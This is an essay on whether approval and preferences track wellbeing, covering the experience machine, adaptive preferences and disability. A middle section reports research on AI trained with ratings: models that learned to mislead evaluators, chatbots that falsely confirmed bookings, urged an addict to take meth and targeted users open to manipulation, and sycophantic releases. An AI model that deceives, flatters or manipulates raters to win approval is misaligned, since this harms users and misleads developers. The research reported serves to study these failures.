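Rowland adapted the story of Boris so that he would be equally happy in either life, and put it to 81 people online. Reality was chosen for him by 73 of them. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box by accident or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the survey badly flawed because people could not answer that the lives were equally good. However, Rowland had asked people to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference. If people had seen no difference, they would also have been about as likely to tick either box, and a 73 to 8 split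 would have been unlikely.

Weijers and Nicholls raise a more serious difficulty, which they call the freebie problem. Suppose you are 99% sure that hedonism is true, but think there is a 1% chance that contact with reality is worth 10 points to Boris. Reality then adds an expected

0.01 × 10 = 0.1 points

to his life and costs him no pleasure. You should choose it for him, although you are almost certain that it is worthless. Rowland's 90% could therefore include many people who give reality hardly any weight.

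This objection works better against Rowland's survey than against Lin. Lin asks which life is better, not which one to choose. Someone only 99% sure of hedonism could judge the two lives equal and still choose the real one, though Weijers and Nicholls treat the two questions as practically the same. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer have another explanation for the intuition. The real novelist and scientist contributes something to the world, so we may be mistaking a morally better life for one that is better for the person living it.

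Another way to avoid the freebie problem is to make the real thing cost money. *Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) is the registered plan for an experiment in which participants choose on behalf of Alex, who wants two economics books with handwritten notes to him from their authors. The alternative is the same books with fake notes that neither Alex nor anyone else could ever tell from genuine ones. Participants decide how much, up to $50, to take from a surprise bonus for Alex so that he gets the genuine notes. If he never learns which books he has, paying for the genuine notes leaves him with less money to enjoy and doesn't improve his experience of the books.

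Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You* reports that, in this kind of experiment, 42% of participants treated a person's welfare as independent of what the person believes, 22% treated it as depending only on belief, and 29% took both the facts and the person's beliefs into account. So about seven in ten gave some weight to facts that would never affect how the person felt. But they may have been respecting the person's wishes, or disapproving of fakes, more than judging what was good for the person. The stakes were also much smaller, since the case involved a signed book rather than a whole life.

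### How much of the refusal is about reality

The share of people who choose the machine ranges from just under 10% to 87%, depending on the story and on whom researchers asked, so no single percentage measures how much people value reality. Among Weijers's students, 84% chose reality when given Nozick's offer, but only 45% chose it in the story of Boris. Nearly half of the original refusals may have come from the wording, mistrust of the machine and attachment to the life people already had. The rest are harder to explain this way, because those students chose reality for Boris even though it meant much less pleasure for him.

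The refusals are therefore decent evidence that many people don't think pleasure is the only thing that is good for them, but they don't reliably show how much pleasure these people would give up for something else. A hedonist can still say these people are mistaken, but then needs an argument like Silverstein's to explain why so many make the same mistake.

There is little evidence from outside English-speaking countries. In a study at a Chinese university in 2021, Inglis described a future in which every sentient being is plugged into a machine that produces a constant, heroin-like high but no simulated world. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that we should want. But people who would accept a machine for themselves may still object to it for everyone, and many participants probably imagined an endless high as boring or disgusting, whatever Inglis told them.

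Everyone in these experiments was also judging a life they had never lived. The students in De Brigard's study had to imagine that their lives were simulated, and Weijers's participants had to rely on his assurance that the machine was wonderful. People who had spent two years inside might answer differently during their ten minutes out of the tank, because they would have experienced the life they were judging.

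## Approval produced by the system being rated

Someone inside the experience machine would sincerely approve of their life, but their approval would be based on beliefs the machine gave them. Chatbots can influence their own ratings in a milder way, because people rate them after a conversation that may have changed what they know, how they feel or what they want.

Developers train chatbots on ratings. They typically collect people's choices between pairs of replies and use them to build a preference model, which predicts how much a person would like a given reply. The chatbot then writes many replies, the preference model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. More useful answers usually score higher, but answers can also score higher when they contain a mistake the rater won't notice, are sycophantic (flattering the rater at the expense of accuracy), or change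 what the rater believes or wants.

### Defending a choice one never made

People can approve of an outcome they did not prefer beforehand. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) demonstrated this in *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task*. They asked 120 people to choose the more attractive face from each of 15 pairs of photographs of women. For some pairs, the experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for reasons. Three times, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead.

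Participants noticed on the spot only 13% of the time that the face they had chosen had been swapped for one they had turned down a few seconds earlier. The figure rose to 26% when the researchers included people who said afterwards that they had suspected something. In the other trials, people explained why they preferred the rejected face, and some mentioned features that only that face had, such as earrings. This effect is known as choice blindness. When the researchers described a hypothetical experiment of this kind to the people who had noticed nothing, 84% of them said they would have spotted the swap.

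In a 2014 follow-up, *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, members of the same group showed people the pairs again. People now tended to choose the face they had wrongly believed was their choice, which politeness to the experimenter doesn't easily explain. In these cases approval followed the outcome and then influenced the next choice.

The stakes were small, and the trick probably would not work on someone choosing a house or a spouse. But most chatbot ratings are just as quick and trivial, so a thumbs-up may also depend more on what a person received than on what they would have asked for.

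### Mistakes that raters don't notice

A model can also gain approval if training makes its mistakes harder to find. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual name for training on people's ratings. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and write programs, then gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether each answer was correct. Training made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. People accepted wrong answers about 24 percentage points more often on the reading questions and 18 points more often on the programs. The trained models selected or invented supporting evidence, and wrote programs that passed the simple tests people ran but failed in other cases.

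Suppose a model gets half of its answers right, and raters approve of 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 60%.

If training raises approval of the wrong answers by 24 points, to 64%, the rate becomes

0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.64 = 72%.

The model was right exactly as often as before, but a developer who saw only the ratings would think it had improved a great deal.

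More time or better tools would have helped these raters, because each question had a correct answer and they were trying to find it. Ratings are harder to correct when a model learns to exploit what its users want to hear. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained chatbots on the approval of users simulated by another language model. One chatbot learned to tell customers that it had made their booking when the booking had failed. Another, acting as a therapist, told a recovering addict to take methamphetamine to get through the working week.

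Even when only 2% of the simulated users responded well to manipulation, the chatbot learned to identify and manipulate them while treating everyone else normally. A random check of its conversations would have found little wrong. Extra safety training and automated judges helped in some settings, but in others they led to subtler manipulation.

These were laboratory demonstrations, and the users in the second one weren't even human. A case with real users followed the next spring.

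### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used every week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals for such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. For this update it added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

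OpenAI's tests before launch mostly missed the problem. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval than to the testers' impressions, and later described this as the wrong call.

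By Sunday 27 April, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed its standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said in a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

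The episode is evidence that ratings can mislead a developer. Users' ratings supported a model that OpenAI withdrew within days, while a few testers who relied on their own impressions had judged it more accurately. Some users also complained publicly. People can like a flattering reply and still dislike a model that flatters, and a compliment may be worth less once they learn that everyone is getting one. How much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up signal is unclear, because OpenAI made several changes at once and called its explanation an early assessment.

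### Advice about personal conflicts

Flattery can do harm because people don't discount it, as Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. They also tested models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Readers had voted that all of these writers were in the wrong, but the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

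They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of these disputes and read a reply that either affirmed them or agreed with the crowd that they were in the wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not. The table compares people who got sycophantic replies with those who didn't:

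| What people reported | Imagined conflicts | Real conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | 62% and 43% higher | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 28% and 21% lower | 10% lower |
| Quality of the reply, trust in the adviser and wish to use it again | Higher | Higher |

People approved more of the advice that made them less willing to repair the relationship, and also said they preferred it. Neither the reply's tone (warm or neutral) nor its stated source (human or AI) made a significant difference to their judgements. One possible reason for the effect, according to a 2025 preprint of the study, is that the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or their point of view.

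The results for real conflicts are harder to interpret because nobody established who had been at fault. Some participants may have had nothing to apologise for, and a chatbot would have been correct to tell them so. The imagined conflicts avoid this problem because readers had already judged who was in the wrong, but participants had less emotion invested and nothing to lose. All three experiments measured intentions rather than actions, so some people who didn't intend to apologise may have done so later.

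### Who prefers flattery

If people generally prefer flattery, a model trained on almost any collection of ratings will learn to flatter. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found only a weak preference for flattery in three public datasets. They compared how often people preferred the more agreeable of two replies with how often they preferred the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment. In all three, the two replies were most often equally agreeable. The preference was also often strongest when the user had said something true, which a model ought to agree with.

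Chatbot Arena was a large exception when users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters. The gap there was 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. People who vote in Chatbot Arena are using the chatbots themselves, whereas HH-RLHF relied on paid workers who judged replies as if they had written the requests. People may mainly enjoy flattery when it is about them. That would fit the results of Cheng and colleagues, whose participants discussed their own conflicts or imagined themselves in one. But the datasets also differ in models, questions and the people who answered, so this is only a guess.

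Developers increasingly use language models instead of people to rate replies, and these models can favour flattery more strongly than people do. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, rewrote replies to make them more sycophantic while changing as little else as possible. People preferred the sycophantic version about half the time, while language model judges preferred it about 75% to 85% of the time.

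Instructions to a judge can have a similar effect. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with a judge that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy, the model wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge played those values down. In a separate test of 14 models, the models wrongly agreed 7 points more often when the researchers put a profile of the user directly before the question. So a chatbot can become more sycophantic even if no human rewarded it for flattery.

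### Why Meta did not train directly on predicted thumbs-up

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta developed 15 versions of a chatbot that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The aim was engagement, meaning how many people chat and how much. The team built a model that predicts whether a user will give a reply a thumbs-up. In a small study, its predictions correlated well with those of the team's main preference model, but the team decided it was unsuitable as a direct reward because a chatbot could exploit it in several ways.

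Users often leave a chatbot's clarifying questions unrated and click only once they have a concrete answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when chatbots thank them and wish them good night, so it favoured flattery. The ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differs between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images, so the predictor could do well by recognising the kind of conversation and ignoring the quality of the reply. It also gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had already sounded.

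The users in these examples clicked sincerely, and nobody had to deceive them. The predictor had learned features that accompany approval, much like the image classifier that detected chest drains instead of collapsed lungs. Nie and colleagues give no figures for the size of each bias.

The team became more cautious after a failed release. They had optimised the twelfth version so hard that a preference model favoured it over the previous version 70.7% of the time on users' conversations. On internal conversations, this win rate fell to 43.7%. When real users tried the new version, the number who chatted with it barely rose, and those who did chatted 2.9% less. The team now aims to keep such win rates below 65%, and uses predicted thumbs-up only to help rank the replies that go into the training data.

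Meta judged all of these signals by their effect on engagement, so its experience doesn't show whether thumbs-up ratings reflect what is good for users. The most successful version increased chatting by 19.4%, which could mean that people enjoyed it more or found it harder to stop.

### Approval in conversations that may mislead people

The largest study of approval in real conversations comes mainly from Anthropic, which makes Claude. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that consumers had with Claude in one week of December 2025, looking for three kinds of distortion. The paper illustrates them with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a local forest. A chatbot could distort this person's view of reality by convincing them that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It could distort their value judgement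 by pressuring them into ranking economic needs above nature when they don't really think so. Or it could distort their action by writing a public comment for them that fails to express their position.

One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one rated the potential for each kind of distortion in the rest, from none to severe. More than 95% of the ratings checked were within one level of human ratings. The team measured the potential for distortion because they could rarely tell from a transcript what a person values or what they do next.

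Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements and for distorted actions was rarer, each between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. For a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, 0.076% would be 76,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software.

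In some of the severe cases, Claude answered "CONFIRMED" to people who believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic", or wrote romantic messages that users seemed to send word for word. Users usually asked for these responses. When Claude distorted someone's view of reality, it most often did so by agreeing with what they already believed, and rarely by making things up.

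To find out whether users approved, the researchers took a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They compared the share of thumbs-up in conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion with the share in all rated conversations. They also looked at conversations that contained signs that the distortion had actually happened:

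| Kind of distortion | Thumbs-up where it was likely | Thumbs-up where it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | Above the overall rate | Above the overall rate |
| Value judgement | Above the overall rate | Well below it |
| Action | Above the overall rate | Well below it |

Most people who had adopted false beliefs kept believing them. Some thanked Claude for opening their eyes, and some ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. By contrast, people who had sent messages that Claude wrote for them often regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". A false belief seems true to the person who holds it, but someone who sends a message that sounds wrong can get an angry reply within minutes. People are therefore more likely to rate bad advice poorly if they act on it and see the result first.

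Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers defined the categories. They often identified a distorted action or judgement by the user's regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. The low ratings don't show that most people who follow a chatbot's script come to disapprove of it, because the researchers may not have counted users who were content or who never came back to complain.

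Sharma and colleagues point out two other limits. Each rating covers a whole conversation, so a user may have liked something unrelated to the distortion. Also, nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. The results were similar across topics, which makes it unlikely that people just give more thumbs-up when they talk about relationships. The researchers claim only that users would probably have rated these conversations lower if they had noticed the distortion and disliked it, not that the distortion caused the approval.

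They also tested a standard Anthropic preference model on 360 prompts designed to elicit distorting replies from Claude. They generated 32 replies to each prompt and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring one from larger and larger sets. The share of distorting replies among those selected barely changed as the sets grew. This preference model didn't strongly encourage distortion, as raw thumbs-up ratings might have, but it did little to prevent it.

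### How much chatbots change people's minds

Many of these users held their beliefs before they talked to the chatbot. A chatbot that could give people new beliefs at will could win approval for almost anything, and chatbots are very persuasive in experiments. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with champion debaters and professional canvassers in nearly 19,000 conversations and found that the AI systems were reliably more persuasive. They were also almost three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to give real money to charity.

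Outside such experiments, chatbots seem to have much less influence. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to use different chatbots for eight weeks. Some used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation with an openly persuasive AI. The covert persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the political danger, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds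 no evidence that AI's persuasive power in studies has carried over to the real world.

These results are evidence against chatbots quietly replacing people's opinions, but weaker evidence against chatbots inflating their own approval. The covert chatbot had to argue against what people already thought, and could do so only when they raised the subject. A chatbot trained for approval is more likely to agree with its users, and the people with persecution fears returned to those fears over dozens of messages. Winning approval also takes less than changing an opinion, since someone can leave a conversation with the same politics as before and still give a thumbs-up to a wrong answer.

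A change of belief doesn't always make approval less trustworthy. *Just the Facts* (2026) tested why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories. When the AI only provided relevant facts and counterarguments, without instructions to persuade, belief still fell by 11.6 points. The effect was much weaker when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned argument. If people who were given the facts later approved of the conversation, they were judging it with better information than they had at the start. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. People may approve of either, so a value learner would have to check how the conversation changed someone's mind before relying on their rating.

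### People who want to hand over the decision

Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that users' ratings could also reflect a robust human desire to let someone else decide. People often leave decisions to doctors and lawyers, and many are glad to do so. Someone who dreads writing to a former partner may want a finished message and give a thumbs-up because they got one. In that case the rating accurately records what they wanted, and a researcher who discounts it is putting an ideal of independence ahead of the user's own wishes.

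The study counts deferring to an AI as harmful only if it leaves people with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't fit their own values. Losing a skill isn't enough, and the researchers don't think people are worse off because they navigate by GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. But the model that rated the conversations couldn't observe users' values, so the conversations it flagged for likely distortion of judgements or actions probably include many in which people delegated willingly and were happy with the result, and there is no good reason to distrust their approval.

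The objection is much weaker when users end up with false beliefs. People defer to a doctor because they expect the doctor to know better, and few would want one who just confirmed their own diagnosis. Claude did roughly this for people who thought they were being followed. Cheng and colleagues also found that sycophantic advice had a stronger effect on people who considered the adviser objective. These people may have been willing to defer to an impartial judge, but the reply they read would have sided with them whatever they had done.

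Researchers could separate the two groups by telling users how often a chatbot sides with people who are in the wrong, then asking whether they still want it to decide for them. Researchers would have much more reason to take those who said yes at their word.

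## Adaptive preferences: contentment shaped by deprivation or disability

Deprivation can change people's wishes, as a chatbot, a drug or an electrode can. Someone who has never had clean water may not want it much, and may say that life is fine. Philosophers call a preference adaptive if the person formed it in response to a restricted set of options. Such a person is sincere and usually isn't torn between two desires, so little in what they say or do would make an observer suspicious. Observers can also be too suspicious, and often assume that a disabled person who reports a good life has merely lowered their expectations.

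### The fox who stopped wanting the grapes

The standard example is a fable in which a hungry fox can't reach some grapes and declares them sour. Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, used it to attack the idea that a policy is good if it gives people what they want. By that standard, nothing is lost by keeping the grapes from the fox, since he thinks they are sour. But Elster (1986), in *The Market and the Forum*, points out that the fox thinks so only because he is convinced he can't have them, so his preference can hardly justify keeping them from him.

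The philosopher Richard Holton, who wrote the preface to a later edition of *Sour Grapes*, adds that if people's desires adapted without limit, every policy would satisfy them, so the advice to satisfy desires would rule nothing out. He also notes that the fable is slightly misleading, because the fox wrongly believes the grapes are sour. A fox that simply stopped wanting grapes would also have an adaptive preference, without being mistaken about anything.

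In Elster's account, people adapt their preferences unconsciously. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* describes the change as a reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach. Elster contrasts this with "character planning", in which people deliberately shape their own desires. He has no objection to a Stoic or a Buddhist who sets out to want less, knowing what they are doing and why. He also thinks the results tend to differ. People who adapt unconsciously often belittle what they can't have, and go further than they need to, while planners more often learn to value what they can have.

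Preferences can also change through learning rather than adaptation. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer the city. She may have found out what city life is like, or she may be making the best of it. Elster's test is whether her preference would reverse if she moved back. If it would, her preference depended on her options. If she has lived in both places and prefers the city wherever she is, she has probably learned something. The test is hard to apply because someone has to change her options to find out.

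Restricted options don't always have this effect. Some people want a thing more because they can't have it, and Elster calls their preferences counter-adaptive.

### Widows who reported no poor health

The economist Amartya Sen applied a similar idea to whole groups in *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (1987). He argues that people who have always been deprived may be used to inequality, unaware that change is possible, or resigned to their fate. It makes sense for them to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems feasible, because this spares them disappointment. Their deprivation then barely shows in measures of happiness or satisfied desire, even if they are still underfed.

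His best-known evidence is a health survey in Singur, near Calcutta, in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Lal and Seal (1949), in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944*, published the results, and Sen made them famous in his 1985 book *Commodities and Capabilities*. The last row of this table follows from the other two:

| What people reported | Widowers | Widows |
|---|---|---|
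| Ill or in "indifferent" health | 48.5% | 2.5% |
| In "indifferent" health | 45.6% | 0% |
| Ill | 2.9% | 2.5% |

Widows and widowers reported definite illness about equally often. Almost the whole gap between them comes from reports of "indifferent" health, which require people to decide for themselves what is normal. That fits Sen's explanation, since a widow who expected to feel weak and tired would not have counted it as a complaint.

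The finding also fits other explanations. The widows may have felt unwell but thought it pointless or improper to say so, which would mean they had adapted their answers but not their view of their health. A figure of exactly zero is also odd for such a vague question, and may mean that the interviewers asked widows the question differently. The figures alone don't show how healthy either group was.

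Sen has better evidence that Indian women were deprived, and it doesn't depend on what anybody said. In the 1980s India had about 93 women for every 100 men, compared with 102 in Africa. He calculates that at the African ratio there would have been about 30 million more women in India. Girls and women under 35 died at higher rates than boys and men of the same age. So even if surveys of these women recorded few complaints, that didn't show they were being treated fairly.

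Adaptation can also make deprivation worse. Sen argues that what each member of a household gets depends partly on how much they seem to contribute and how far they recognise interests of their own. He cites Maria Mies's study of lace makers in Narsapur, in southern India. The women's lace sold on the world market, but because they made it at home and saw it as a supplement to their husbands' work, they could not bargain for a fair wage. According to Sen, this reduced both the household's earnings and the women's share of them.

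In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women whose view of their own conditions changed. She visited them in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, also in southern India, where they were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this before a government programme brought them together to discuss their situation. They knew no other way of living, and did not consider their conditions unhealthy or themselves malnourished. By the time Nussbaum met them, they were demanding clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker.

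Surveys before and after the programme would probably have shown a decline in satisfaction. Part of the change came from the women learning about nutrition and hygiene. Once people know what dirty water does to them, their wish for clean water hardly needs further explanation, even if a sceptic could say that the organisers, who had their own aims, gave the women new wishes.

### Where the preference came from

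Elster couldn't say exactly what was wrong with the fox's preference. He thought it lacked autonomy, but admitted he had no positive definition of autonomy and instead listed processes that undermine it. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, tries to supply what is missing. An unconscious origin can't be enough to make a preference suspect, because people rarely make themselves hungry or sleepy on purpose, and nobody thinks this makes eating and sleeping suspect.

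Colburn answers that the influence on the fox is covert, meaning that it can explain his preference only while he is unaware of it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Roger Crisp, in which a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film. People come out wanting ice cream and suppose that they want it because it tastes good. If they learn about the adverts, they may find their own reasons for wanting it, or they may reject the craving as foreign. Either way, the adverts alone no longer explain a preference that they sincerely hold. Likewise, the fox can't go on believing that the grapes are sour once he realises that his only reason for thinking so is that he can't reach them.

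This separates the fox from the Stoic, but it doesn't rule out the preferences of some people who are plainly badly off. Colburn himself imagines a woman who is always hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can get as much of it as possible. Because nothing about her preference is covert, he counts it as character planning, but he adds that there may still be something wrong with her situation.

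Nussbaum describes a real woman, Jayamma, who saw her position with similar clarity. Jayamma spent decades carrying bricks on her head at a kiln in Kerala, while men did lighter work for more pay. She didn't protest, because she knew this was how things were and saw no point in getting upset about something she couldn't change. If she could have given that explanation herself, her acceptance wasn't covert either.

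Judging preferences by how they formed can also rule out too many of them. Nussbaum points out that children who want to fly like birds drop the wish when they discover they can't, and are probably better off for it. Elster's theory needs a way to distinguish these children from the women who never asked for clean water.

### What the preference is for

Nussbaum judges adaptive preferences by what people have stopped wanting. She lists ten central capabilities, which are real opportunities for things like health, bodily safety, education and a say in politics. A preference is suspect if it leads someone to accept going without one of them. It is therefore suspect when people stop wanting clean water, which they need for health, but not when they stop wanting to fly, which isn't on the list. Because the list consists of opportunities, a preference for religious fasting isn't suspect as long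 as the person could choose to eat.

People who don't want the opportunity itself are a harder case. Nussbaum's list includes being able to use the senses, but some deaf people who grew up with sign language have no wish to hear. If we judge preferences only by their content, theirs is as suspect as the villagers' acceptance of dirty water.

The philosopher Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), adds two conditions about the person's history. On her account, a preference is inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it in conditions that were bad for her flourishing, and if she would not have formed it in better ones. If a deaf woman had a loving family, good schools and many friends who sign, her preferences about being deaf would clearly not count as inappropriately adaptive, even if deafness counted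 against her flourishing.

The last condition requires guessing what someone would have wanted in a life she never had. Her behaviour can also be misleading. A mother may give most of the food to her sons because she will depend on them in old age, even though she values her own health as much as anyone does and would eat properly if she had a pension. Her preferences may be sound even though her options are bad. Khader stresses that people often confuse trade-offs like this with adaptive preferences.

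### Whether the person would stand by it

The philosopher Donald Bruckner argues that many adaptive preferences are rational and worth pursuing, and that we can identify them by asking whether the person would endorse them on reflection. For example, someone who gave up hope of becoming a concert pianist and now loves teaching children may understand how her preferences changed and be glad that they did.

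But reflection can be adaptive too. Colburn discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a woman raised to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient desires, so on reflection she would side with obedience. Friedman thinks the woman might be more autonomous if she acted on her reluctance, and Colburn adds that the woman may have come to value obedience because her society offers independent women so little.

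The considered judgement was the one to trust in the case of Frankfurt's unwilling addict, but here it is the more suspect of the two. Parfit's proposal to count only preferences about a whole life has the same problem, since a woman can adapt her idea of a good life as well as her feelings about the dishes.

Together, the tests would catch more cases than any one of them alone. The hungry woman passes Colburn's test but not Nussbaum's, and the obedient wife would pass Bruckner's but probably not Colburn's. However, anyone who judges preferences by their content must already have some idea of what is good for people, which is what we were supposed to learn from the preferences.

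### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Critics think talk of adaptive preferences is paternalistic. In his 1986 essay, Elster imagines an opponent who agrees that such preferences are undesirable but warns that people who want power would misuse any institution for removing them. Elster replies that censorship isn't the only alternative to taking preferences as they are. People can filter their own preferences, and public discussion can change them. But he doubts this is a complete answer, because the people with the time and inclination to discuss politics are mostly privileged and could end up deciding for everyone else.

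The worry is greatest in foreign aid, where people who aren't poor often question the preferences of people who are. Khader replies that an aid worker who thinks a woman has an adaptive preference has reason to ask about her life, her options and why she chooses as she does, but not to overrule her. Khader also rejects the idea that deprivation distorts everything a person wants. A woman may accept eating less than her brothers and still fight for her daughter's schooling. Khader wants people from many cultures to work out a minimal account of flourishing together, so that aid workers don't simply impose their own.

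This answer works well as long as there is time to talk and the help consists of new options, such as a well that a village can ignore without much harm. It works less well if the woman listens, understands and still says no, because the aid worker still has to either accept her answer or claim to know better.

### When outsiders mistake adjustment for damage

Disabled people who say they are content are often suspected of having merely adapted to their condition. In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with serious and persistent disabilities, 54.3% said that their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this the "disability paradox", because most outsiders assume that such a life must be bad. Disability still made a difference to these people, since nearly half gave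 a lower rating, and many of those spoke of pain, fatigue and loss of control over their bodies.

In locked-in syndrome, a more extreme case, brainstem damage leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed, and many communicate by moving their eyes. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) reviewed the research in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* and reported that patients' quality of life is better than carers and relatives tend to assume.

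*Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* summarises the best-known study, a 2011 survey by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues. Of 65 patients, 72% said they were happy, and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. But only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their part in social life.

Bruno's team had invited 168 members of a French patients' association. Of these, 91 replied (54%), and 65 gave usable answers about their quality of life (39%). The 72% therefore represents 47 people. If everyone whose answer is missing was unhappy, the true share among those invited would be

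47 / 168 = 28%,

and if they were all happy it would be

(47 + 103) / 168 = 89%.

The truth is probably somewhere between these extremes, but the survey can't show where. People who join an association may also have more support than those who don't, and patients who answer with a carer's help may hesitate to complain.

In the same survey, 58% of patients did not want doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, and 7% expressed a wish for euthanasia. If all 65 patients answered both questions, at least 30% were happy and also didn't want resuscitation (72 + 58 − 100 = 30). Someone can enjoy their life and still fear what another cardiac arrest would do to them. But a doctor who inferred patients' wishes about treatment from their happiness would often get them wrong.

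Happiness in these patients seems to last. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues (2015), in *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome*, surveyed 39 people in 2007 and again in 2013. Nearly three quarters reported a stable or improved quality of life, and their quality of life was unrelated to how severe their physical handicap had been at the start. But the follow-up could include only people who had survived the six years, and they may have been better off from the beginning.

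Current patients and outsiders might disagree only because outsiders don't know what the condition is like. Dylan Smith and colleagues tested this in 2006 with people who had a colostomy, a surgical opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Current patients rated life with a colostomy more highly than the general public did. Former patients also gave lower ratings than current patients, even though they had lived with a colostomy before surgeons reversed it.

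By Elster's reversal test, this looks like adaptation, since the favourable verdict disappeared once people's colostomies were reversed. But the later verdict isn't necessarily right. Former patients may misremember how they felt, perhaps because they assume the operation must have improved their lives. They may also have suffered more at the time than permanent patients do, since someone who expects to have a colostomy for only a few months has less reason to get used to it.

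In a 2009 paper, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that people misapply the idea of adaptive preference to disability. Many disabled people say that they are content with their bodies and wouldn't want to change them. When critics dismiss this as adaptation, it is usually because they have already assumed that disability is bad for people. Someone could use the same reasoning to dismiss what a gay man says about his life in a homophobic society. He too belongs to a group that faces hardship, and might have had an easier life otherwise, but few people would now take his contentment as a sign of damage.

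Barnes's argument shows that critics need independent evidence of harm before they discount what someone says. Sen had such evidence in the death rates of Indian women, but an outsider's horror at imagining paralysis doesn't qualify. The argument doesn't show that every disability is harmless, and the patients who dislike their colostomies or their exclusion from social life are also entitled to be believed.

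### The same rating from different lives

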